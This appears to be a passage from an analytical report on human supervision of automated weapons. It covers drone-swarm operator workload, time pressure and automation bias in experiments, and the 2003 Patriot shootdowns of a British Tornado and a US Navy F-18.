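One way to lower the arrival rate is to have machines request help less often. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (Raeissi and Farinelli, 2018) simulates robot boats monitoring water quality. When a boat runs into trouble, it must either queue for a human operator or carry on alone. A boat with a low battery has a 90 per cent chance of failing if it carries on, but one about to lose its radio link has only a 20 per cent chance. The boats learned from experience when to queue, taking into account how many others were waiting. This cut the team's idle time by up to 68 per cent, compared with a system where every boat queued and the operator served them in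 order.

Using this method for armed drones would again raise the question of human control, because a drone that acts without consulting an officer may attack the wrong target, while a boat risks a breakdown. Software can shorten the officer's queue by referring fewer attacks for approval, but someone has to decide beforehand which attacks it may carry out without approval.

### How many drones one person can supervise

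Today's rules mostly avoid the problem by limiting how many drones each person controls. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, notes that US civil rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. It also cites DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which in 2019 described at least one operator per vehicle as normal for military drones.

Researchers estimate the upper limit with a measure called fan-out. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give it as

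(NT + IT)/IT

where NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly for five minutes by itself and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can handle 11. In queueing terms, fan-out is the number of drones at which utilisation reaches 100 per cent, so it leaves no slack. If several of the 11 need attention at the same moment, some will wait. An early simulation study of a search task found that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). The researchers who ran it thought that the number would depend heavily on the task.

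Field exercises have since gone far beyond eight vehicles per user. In November 2021, two teams in DARPA's OFFSET programme sent swarms of small drones and ground robots through a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. One user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, with a system that Taranta and colleagues helped build at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of two commanders over twelve shifts. On the main days, a commander supervised 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, started plans the team had written beforehand and ordered tactics such as watching a building. Software could then choose which vehicles to send. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing,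 posture and speech, and an algorithm estimated workload every five seconds. It classed 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The commanders crossed the overload threshold often but briefly, and they could still complete their missions.

The researchers answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but the conditions were favourable. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other people swapped batteries and acted as safety spotters. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from an older model, which could hide moments when the commander had too much to look at. Most importantly, printed tags similar to QR codes stood in for enemies and civilians, and the vehicles identified them from a list, so nobody had to judge whether a real person was a soldier.

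The commanders managed such numbers because they gave orders to groups. In an Oregon State University article, Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play and said that one person could not drive that many vehicles individually. If one 30-second order directs 20 drones, each drone takes 1.5 seconds of the operator's time, and the fan-out limit rises from 11 drones to about 200.

Group orders work when many vehicles need the same instruction, but each possible target still needs its own check. Suppose each of 100 drones finds one possible target every half-hour. The commander would receive about 3.3 a minute, which is more than the officer in the queue example can handle even if she does nothing else. One person may therefore be able to steer a swarm of 100 drones but not to approve its attacks one by one.

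A more recent paper, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), reports two studies in which a total of 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. The first study had 16 participants and swarms of 4 to 20 drones, with the size changing by at most two between clips. The second had 18 participants and swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16.

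Small changes in swarm size made little difference to accuracy. After a small decrease, participants tended to report at least as much workload as if the swarm had always been that size, as though some of the earlier effort had carried over. When the swarm grew by eight drones at once, accuracy fell below that of people who had already been watching a swarm of the larger size. Accuracy improved when the swarm shrank by eight. This suggests that a sudden surge may hurt performance by more than the extra work alone would, an effect that neither M/M/1 nor fan-out captures. But the study is weak evidence about combat because the sample was small and the task was very simple. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software can do most such monitoring, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and solving new problems.

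The display matters too. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality table for controlling drone fleets, warns that operators of larger fleets must keep switching between individual drones and the wider mission, which can weaken their situation awareness. Many current displays make this harder by spreading information across separate camera feeds, data panels and maps.

### What overloaded people do

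In 1960 the American behavioural scientist James G. Miller published a paper on what happens when living systems receive more information than they can process. He argued that systems at every level, including nerve cells and individual people, show similar performance curves under overload and defend themselves in similar ways, and he listed seven such responses. The three workarounds that Hill and Gerras predict (bundling, deference and changed settings) fit his list fairly well.

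| Miller's response | Example in an operations room | Closest behaviour in Hill and Gerras |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Never looking at a track | Bundling, if nobody looks at the items inside |
| Error | Labelling a friendly aircraft hostile | A result of overload, not a workaround |
| Queuing | Leaving recommendations for a quieter moment | Changing settings to allow longer response times |
| Filtering | Looking only at tracks marked urgent | Changing settings to lower the priority of some decisions |
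| Approximation | Judging a whole group "probably hostile" | Bundling, or changing settings to show only summaries |
| Multiple channels | Sharing the work with a colleague or machine | Deferring to the machine, or changing settings so that it decides more alone |
| Escape | Leaving the console or switching off the display | Giving up |

The fit does not confirm the predictions, because Miller's categories are so broad that almost anything an overloaded officer did would fall into one of them. The evidence for each behaviour has to come from elsewhere, and its strength varies a lot.

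Queuing needs little evidence, since decisions must wait if they arrive faster than someone can make them. Omission and filtering have support from civilian research. In a review of earlier work, *Factors Predicting Information Overload During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Digital Age* describes overloaded people as becoming too selective, ignoring large amounts of information and needing more time to take in the rest. Needing more time is especially harmful in a queue, because the officer slows down just as more decisions arrive. Error has some support from the swarm experiment, in which participants made more mistakes after a sudden jump in the number of drones.

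Sharing the work can help a lot. In the queue example with 2.7 arrivals a minute, a second officer working from the same queue would cut the mean time to an answer from 200 seconds to about 25. Hill and Gerras object that nobody is free to help in the worst moments. That is a reason to have spare officers on duty before an attack, but it does not show that extra people could not keep up.

Hill and Gerras offer a real case for only one of the three workarounds, deferring to the machine. They quote a user of Israel's Lavender system who spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This is direct testimony that a person in the loop stopped exercising much judgement, but it does not show that he did so because targets arrived too fast. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each would take only 20 minutes. He may have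 had other duties, been under pressure from his superiors or trusted the system a lot. Experiments on reliance under time pressure can separate these causes better than one man's account.

Bundling is partly demonstrated. The OFFSET commanders successfully bundled the movements of 90 vehicles, using a system that was built for bundling and that they had trained to use that way. They knew what each order would set in motion. There is no comparable evidence about bundling attacks, where a single wrong item in the batch can kill someone. Hill and Gerras also expect bundling to start differently, with officers approving recommendations in batches out of desperation. That would move the officers from in the loop to on the loop while everyone went on claiming that a human approved each decision.

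Hill and Gerras describe four kinds of setting that an officer might change: the priority of decisions, the time allowed for them, the amount of information displayed and how much the machine handles alone. They expect such changes to become routine because each one solves an urgent problem while the harm builds up unnoticed elsewhere in the system. An officer who extends her own response time, for example, may upset the timing of units waiting for her answer. The mechanism is plausible, but they cite no case of it, so their prediction is conjecture. This workaround is easier to prevent than the other two because an armed force can lock the settings or record every change. But locking them would not shorten the queue, and officers could still approve whatever the machine recommended.

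## How deadlines change human judgement and reliance on machine advice

An officer who approves whatever a machine recommends may be short of time, may trust the machine too much, or may know that the machine's judgement is better than hers. Psychologists try to separate these explanations by giving people the same task with more or less time, and with or without advice from a machine. In these experiments, time pressure consistently makes people less accurate when they work without advice, but the results are mixed on whether it makes them defer to machines.

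### Trading accuracy for speed

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, is a standard account of quick choices between two answers. Suppose an officer has to judge whether a radar track is hostile or friendly. She collects unreliable evidence over time: the track turns towards the ship, then climbs, then fails to answer a radio call. She decides when the running total favours one answer strongly enough to reach a threshold. A lower threshold lets her answer sooner but makes it more likely that a few misleading signs will lead her to the wrong answer.

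If both answers are equally likely and need equally strong evidence, an officer who wants to be right a share p of the time needs an average of

c(2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p))

seconds, where c is smaller when the evidence is clearer. If c is 6 seconds, she needs about 5 seconds to be right 80 per cent of the time, 11 seconds for 90 per cent, 16 for 95 per cent and 22 for 98 per cent. Cutting her time from 22 seconds to 16 costs her three percentage points, while cutting it from 11 to 5 costs her ten.

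Clearer evidence can compensate for having less time. If a better sensor doubles the useful evidence arriving each second without adding noise, c falls to a quarter of its previous value, and the officer reaches 90 per cent in under three seconds.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured the trade-off between speed and accuracy in 45 novices who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants glimpsed the whole image briefly, then saw only a small window that they moved with a mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each bag was searched. The group with 10 seconds per bag got 90.4 per cent right, and the group with 5 seconds got 83.7 per cent right. The hurried group moved the window faster but searched less of the bags that held no weapon.

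Most of the extra errors were missed weapons. The experiment's rules may explain part of this, because a bag counted as safe if the participant had not answered when time ran out. An officer who must approve a strike works under a similar rule, since the target escapes if she does not approve it in time.

The hurried group also relied more on where they expected the weapon to be. In each half of the experiment, 70 per cent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Participants with 10 seconds found weapons equally well in every part of the image, but those with 5 seconds did 4.8 percentage points better when the weapon was in the usual quarter. A crew that is short of time may do worse against an attack from an unexpected direction.

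### How people cope with a deadline

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, list the usual responses to a deadline, which overlap with Miller's list for overloaded people. People filter information or leave some out. They work faster, though they are less likely to rely on speed alone as the deadline tightens. They may also stick to one strategy when a better one is available. For example, an officer who has learned to deal with the fastest tracks first may keep doing so when slow drones are the main threat.

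*The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) reviews evidence that simple rules can produce better choices than a thorough comparison when time is short, because someone who runs out of time is better off knowing a little about several good options than a lot about one or two. It also describes an experiment in which more people failed to answer as the deadline tightened. A small group accounted for all the failures, which suggests that some people cope much worse with deadlines than others.

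Experts often decide without comparing options. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about hard decisions they had made at the scene. The commanders usually recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of one action that should work and imagined carrying it out. They went ahead unless they foresaw a serious problem, in which case they adjusted the plan or thought of another.

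Recognition of this kind makes a 10-second deadline more manageable for a destroyer captain, who may know at once what a steep, fast track means. But in 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, agreed that such intuition should be trusted only when a situation offers reliable cues and people have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Missile crews practise often in simulators but see few real attacks, and an enemy has good reason to disguise its attacks.

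In *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998) studied 29 senior Israeli air force commanders in 74 sessions on a training simulator. As enemy aircraft attacked, each commander decided which fighters to send, divert or keep on standby. The sessions differed in whether the display showed complete information and whether the commander's time was limited. Time pressure usually made performance worse, though not always.

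Complete information usually improved performance, but mid-level field commanders gained nothing from it when they were short of time. A denser sensor network can give a commander a fuller picture, but the extra detail may be useless if the commander has no time to take it in. The most senior commanders changed their earlier decisions less often than the field commanders. They may have judged better the first time or paid less attention to new information.

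### Whether haste makes people defer

Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people turn to software when time runs short. They analysed data from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who matched Tomahawk cruise missiles to planned strikes. Participants could choose each match by hand or ask the software for a plan. The software's plans always met the fixed requirements, such as the warhead each strike needed, but were usually not the best available.

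Each participant did the task twice, with five minutes for each run. In one run, new orders arrived with 90 seconds left and reversed the priorities, so that the least important strikes became the most important. The odds of a participant making more use of the software were twice as high in that run (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither performance nor the sequences of steps participants followed to solve the problem changed significantly.

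The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate change in performance. The new orders also spoiled work that participants had already done, so the deadline was not the only source of pressure. Asking the software for a plan is not in itself automation bias. The best performer in the hurried run trusted the software, asked it for a new plan and then improved the result by changing one pair of missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have asked for its help but had been under too much pressure to think clearly.

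*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found that, in a simulated search for targets from a drone, people with less time depended more on an automated aid. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

Another experiment that Rice and Keller published in 2009 shows why time pressure can help. People with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did at least as well as the aid, according to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013). Tunstall and Rice then varied the difficulty of the search and found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find.

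People who follow a machine's advice under time pressure can keep doing so after the pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students at New Mexico State University worked with an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time. Students who had been under time pressure in the first session still followed the aid in the second, even when they had enough time to overrule it. They did as well as before because the aid was still reliable. If an enemy had learned to fool the aid between sessions, this habit would have hurt their performance.

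Rieger and colleagues found no such increase in their luggage experiment. For half the bags, an aid told participants whether there was a weapon, and it was right 85 per cent of the time. Participants got 86.3 per cent right with the aid and 88.3 per cent without it, and the hurried group did not rely on it more than the other group. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments used much harsher time limits. Participants in the luggage experiment also had little reason to defer to an aid that was less accurate than they were.

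In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey asked people to find letters hidden in simulated medical images. Time pressure made people worse at the task when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which suggests that they accepted its advice without checking it thoroughly. But people using the aid always did worse than the aid would have done alone. People can therefore overrule a machine too often even when they check too little to catch its mistakes.

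Explaining a machine's advice does not remove the harm from a short deadline. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, had people accept or reject a machine's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. Participants judged the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. Showing them more of the machine's reasoning improved their accuracy overall but did not offset the effect of the shorter deadline. Explanations also take time to read, so they may be least useful to an officer under the tightest deadlines.

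How people can divide their time may matter as well as how much they have. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in ambulance services, cites studies in which people relied more on AI if they had little time to look at a case before seeing the AI's suggestion. It also cites studies in which people followed AI less blindly when they had enough time after the advice arrived. An officer with 15 seconds might therefore do better if the display withheld the machine's label for the first five, so that she could form her own view of the track before seeing it.

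### Experts and soldiers with machine advice

Experienced professionals can also rely more on a machine when they are hurried. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested 28 pathology specialists, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran for half the images.

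Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, when the expert kept the original estimate, to 1, when the expert adopted the machine's. The countdown raised the average from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but statistically significant increase. If an expert's first estimate was 20 per cent and the machine's estimate was 40 per cent, the countdown would move the final answer from 29.6 per cent to 30.8 per cent.

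Automation bias was no more frequent with the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues counted a case when an expert moved from the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold, which matters for DNA tests, to the wrong side after seeing a wrong machine estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 answers both with and without the countdown. The average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 widely varying cases in each group, chance could easily have produced the difference.

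The machine reduced the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Practice may explain some of the gain, because everyone used the machine in the second round. More experienced specialists relied on it less.

Heavy workload can have a similar effect to a deadline. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 active-duty military aviators several simulated flying tasks at once. The aviators were more likely to follow prompts to use automation when their workload was high, and they scored better when they used it more. Their stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it, so a commander cannot learn much about a crew's reliance by asking how much they trust it.

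*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a Belgian experiment in which time pressure affected how responsible people felt for an attack. In the experiment, 36 cadets and officers acted as drone operators and decided whether to strike. They had either 15 seconds or 4 to decide, and an AI system advised them in half the trials. Some cases were clear, while in others they had to weigh the chance to kill enemies and protect allies against the risk to civilians.

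Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the cases that clearly favoured attacking, 2 per cent of the cases that clearly favoured holding back and 60 per cent of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues had expected haste to make people rely more on the AI system, but they report no effect of time or advice on the share of attacks. But that share is a poor test of reliance. If the advice favours attacking in some cases and holding back in others, people could follow it much more often without changing the overall share.

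After each decision, participants rated their responsibility from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75.2 without the AI system and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 when participants had 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 when they had 4. The decreases are small, but they suggest that a person who formally approves a strike may feel a little less responsible for it when a machine advises and time is short.

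*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, about half of it wrong by design, and the person could change their answer.

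The cadets were less likely than the public to follow the AI system's wrong advice. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the gap but say they cannot prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent for the public. The task had only two possible answers, so the public did barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Some of what the study counts as automation bias may therefore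 have been sensible. However, the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores.

The task imposed a deadline of either 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft. But Kahn and colleagues do not compare results between the two limits, so the study cannot show whether time pressure made people more likely to follow the machine's advice.

### Ignoring good advice

Algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement, can be as harmful as trusting a machine too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who rejected correct data from their combat system before shooting down an airliner in 1988.

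They also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent, and conclude that people ignore good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the public's percentages seem to include rounds where the advice agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject. Those percentages are based on 1,592 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which the public would have received AI advice (about 1,580, given 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds).

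*Leaving money on the table* (2025) provides better evidence of under-use. Its 127 participants tried to detect a signal with and without an aid, and the researchers compared their results with the best possible use of the aid. Participants always fell short of that standard, and by the most when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they had the most to gain. Training officers only to be suspicious of machines could make under-use worse.

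### When deferring beats a hurried check

Whether an officer should defer to a machine depends on more than whether it is usually right. Suppose an aid correctly labels 90 per cent of hostile tracks and 90 per cent of harmless ones. An officer reviews only the tracks it labels hostile, and her ship fires if she agrees. As in the earlier example, she is right 80 per cent of the time after a 5-second check and 98 per cent after a 22-second check, and we assume her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's.

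The table shows what happens to 1,000 tracks when half are hostile and when only 10 are. The numbers are rounded.

| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | What the officer does | Hostile tracks missed | Harmless tracks fired on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Defers to the aid | 50 | 50 |
| 500 | Checks for 5 seconds | 140 | 10 |
| 500 | Checks for 22 seconds | 59 | 1 |
| 10 | Defers to the aid | 1 | 99 |
| 10 | Checks for 5 seconds | 3 | 20 |
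| 10 | Checks for 22 seconds | 1 | 2 |

When half the tracks are hostile, deferring to the machine leads to 100 mistakes, while the officer's hurried check leads to 150, because the officer stops 40 mistaken shots but also rejects 90 correct warnings. Deferring is better unless a mistaken shot is more than about twice as bad as a missed missile.

When only 10 tracks are hostile, the hurried check is much better than deferring to the aid. The aid is still right 90 per cent of the time, but it labels 108 tracks hostile and only nine of them are. An officer who checks each of the 108 for 5 seconds prevents 79 mistaken shots but misses about two more missiles. Deferring is better only if a missed missile is more than about 44 times as bad as a mistaken shot.

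An officer's check works less well if she and the aid make the same mistakes. For example, both may misidentify an airliner whose transponder is off. The officer may also shift her judgement towards the aid's label once she has seen it, as the pathologists did. If she always agrees with the aid, her 5 seconds of checking delay the shot without correcting any errors.

A 22-second check is more accurate, but a captain who has 9 to 15 seconds can't make it, and an officer who receives three or more hostile labels a minute would fall behind. A crew that can't check carefully in time may gain more from an aid with fewer false alarms than from any instruction to be vigilant.

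### From the laboratory to a crew in combat

That haste reduces accuracy is the finding most likely to hold in combat, since it appeared among students looking at luggage, pathologists working alone and Israeli commanders in a simulator. The sizes of the effects are much less certain, and whether haste increases reliance on machine advice seems to depend on the aid, the task and how tight the deadline is.

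Professional crews may rely on machines more or less than students do. The more experienced pathologists relied less on machine advice. But in the missile-planning experiment, an experienced US Air Force officer readily accepted the software's plan because his work had taught him to trust such tools. How much soldiers rely on machines probably depends on which systems they have trained with and how often they have seen them fail. The West Point cadets had not yet served as officers, and their task tested how well they could compare shapes, which is only part of identifying an aircraft in combat.

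The stakes in the missile-planning experiment were also much lower than in combat. The best performer won a $60 gift certificate, and no lives were at risk. Some participants still felt overwhelmed when their orders changed, so fear may make the effects of haste worse in combat. Drills could reduce these effects, because a trained crew has already practised how to respond.

Most of these experiments also presented one case after another, whereas a real crew may watch a quiet screen for hours and then have to act within seconds. People are slow to regain control after long monitoring. Half the bags in the luggage experiment held a weapon, but hostile tracks may be rare near a busy air route. The table shows that this difference alone can change whether a hurried check is worth making. Participants also mostly worked alone, while crew members can correct one another or spread a mistake.

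The experiment with Israeli commanders came closest to a real air battle, but it did not test machine advice. None of these experiments combined a trained crew, a deadline of seconds, rare threats and an aid that occasionally failed, though an armed force with a good simulator could run one that did.

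## Why a supervisor's veto can come too late: the Patriot crews of 2003

American Patriot crews worked under all of these conditions during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These trained soldiers had about a minute to decide, real attacks were rare, and their software sometimes mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. In less than two weeks, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed the three people aboard.

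Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and it reports to a battalion headquarters. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop and must authorise firing. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, and the battery fires unless the operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

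### What a veto requires

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer on air defence, reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale for sharing control between operators and computers. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, it gives the operator "a restricted time to veto". At step seven, it acts and then informs the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode matches step five and its automatic mode step six. But if the operator needs more time than the veto period allows, step six is no different in practice from step seven.

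To stop a mistaken shot, an operator has to notice that the machine is about to fire, understand that it is wrong, decide to stop it and press the right control. The veto works only if

n + u + d + a < W

where the letters on the left are the times for noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, and W is the time before the shot becomes irreversible. Suppose W is 15 seconds. An operator who has been following the track closely might need 1, 5, 3 and 1 seconds, a total of 10. One who has been watching a quiet screen for hours might need 4, 10, 3 and 2, a total of 19. The second operator reaches the right answer four seconds too late. In semi-automatic mode, the same slow operator would have prevented the shot.

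An operator can also fail at any of the four steps. If the operator succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, and the failures are unrelated, the veto works only 66 per cent of the time.

### Why watching makes people slow

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. People are bad at watching for failures, and they get worse at taking over because the machine now does the work that used to keep them in practice.

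Operators' ability to notice events suffers first. Research cited by Hawley and colleagues found that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can fill it in without thinking. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the invasion, described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

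A supervisor also takes longer to understand what is happening. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People who had left the decisions to the system took longer to decide after the failure and had poorer situation awareness. The loss was smaller when people had kept a larger part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed most of it to the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it. A Patriot operator could likewise see a track on the screen without having worked out where it came from or what else it could be.

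Deciding and acting depend on skill, which fades without practice. Simulators help, but Hawley warns that they are hard to use to train for extreme situations, when a person most needs to intervene.

Researchers have measured the whole process most often in drivers. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when the car prompted them, with no emergency. They typically took about four and a half seconds if they had been watching the road and six if they had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A system designed around the typical time would give many drivers too little, and some took far longer than the five-second pause that ARI proposes before an attack.

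Drivers may also take the wheel before they have regained full control of the car. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In *Take Over!* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but handled the situation worse.

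These times do not transfer directly to a missile crew. A driver who gets a takeover alert knows to intervene, while a Patriot operator usually gets no signal that the machine is wrong. The only alarm is the machine's warning of an attack, which suggests that firing is right. A driver can also see the road, but an operator has to infer what is in the sky from symbols on a screen. But a crew has more training than an ordinary driver and more than one person to spot a mistake.

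### How automatic fire became normal

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft were unlikely to be that high, and in a nuclear war the Army would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic. During its development, Hawley and his colleagues found that its software handled unusual or ambiguous situations poorly, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, crews were officially advised not to use automatic mode.

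That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Engaging a ballistic missile involves too many fast steps for a person to take part in each one, so crews switched to automatic mode. In the first week, stray signals from American radars, jammers and other equipment created false targets on Patriot screens. The batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles at 20 such targets, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, and soldiers had no part in the decisions to fire.

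Patriot units then changed to a manual procedure. Engineers also corrected the software and put makeshift shrouds over the backs of the radars. The Department of Defense found no false engagements after 23 January 1991. These changes came too close together to show how much the return to human approval contributed.

The Army came out of the war more confident than cautious. By 2002 its guidance had made automatic engagement the default, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

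### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery detected it. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it flying straight at the battery's crew.

The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They received no reply and fired in self-defence. The interceptor killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

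The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Royal Air Force board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. The deadline existed only because the software had misclassified the Tornado, which was coming in to land, as a missile.

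Accounts differ on which mode the Patriot batteries were in. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode. But the Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile themselves, and Kahn and colleagues at CSET write that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the shot in semi-automatic mode. In the Tornado case, then, the crew probably approved a launch too early rather than vetoing one too late. If so, the battery would not have fired by itself while they waited. They fired because the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

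The board also found causes that had nothing to do with how fast the crew thought:

- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and was much too broad for Iraq.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.
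- The battery lacked the codes for one type of IFF query, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.

A working transponder would have prevented the shot however the crew had been trained. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

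### The F-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, some commanders wanted an additional check before a battery fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could still select a target, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command centre accepted the report. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". The crews treated the reports as independent confirmation, although similar equipment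 can produce the same error.

The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director wanted only to prepare for a shot. But the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired two interceptors, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

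The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch. Central Command, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, said that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and two missiles launched, in breach of the procedures for reaching that status. That wording is closer to Hawley's account.

The sources also disagree about what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the crews mistook White's F-18 for a missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. In his version, the interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted meeting point, searched for a missile and detected the F-18. The crew may never have known for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

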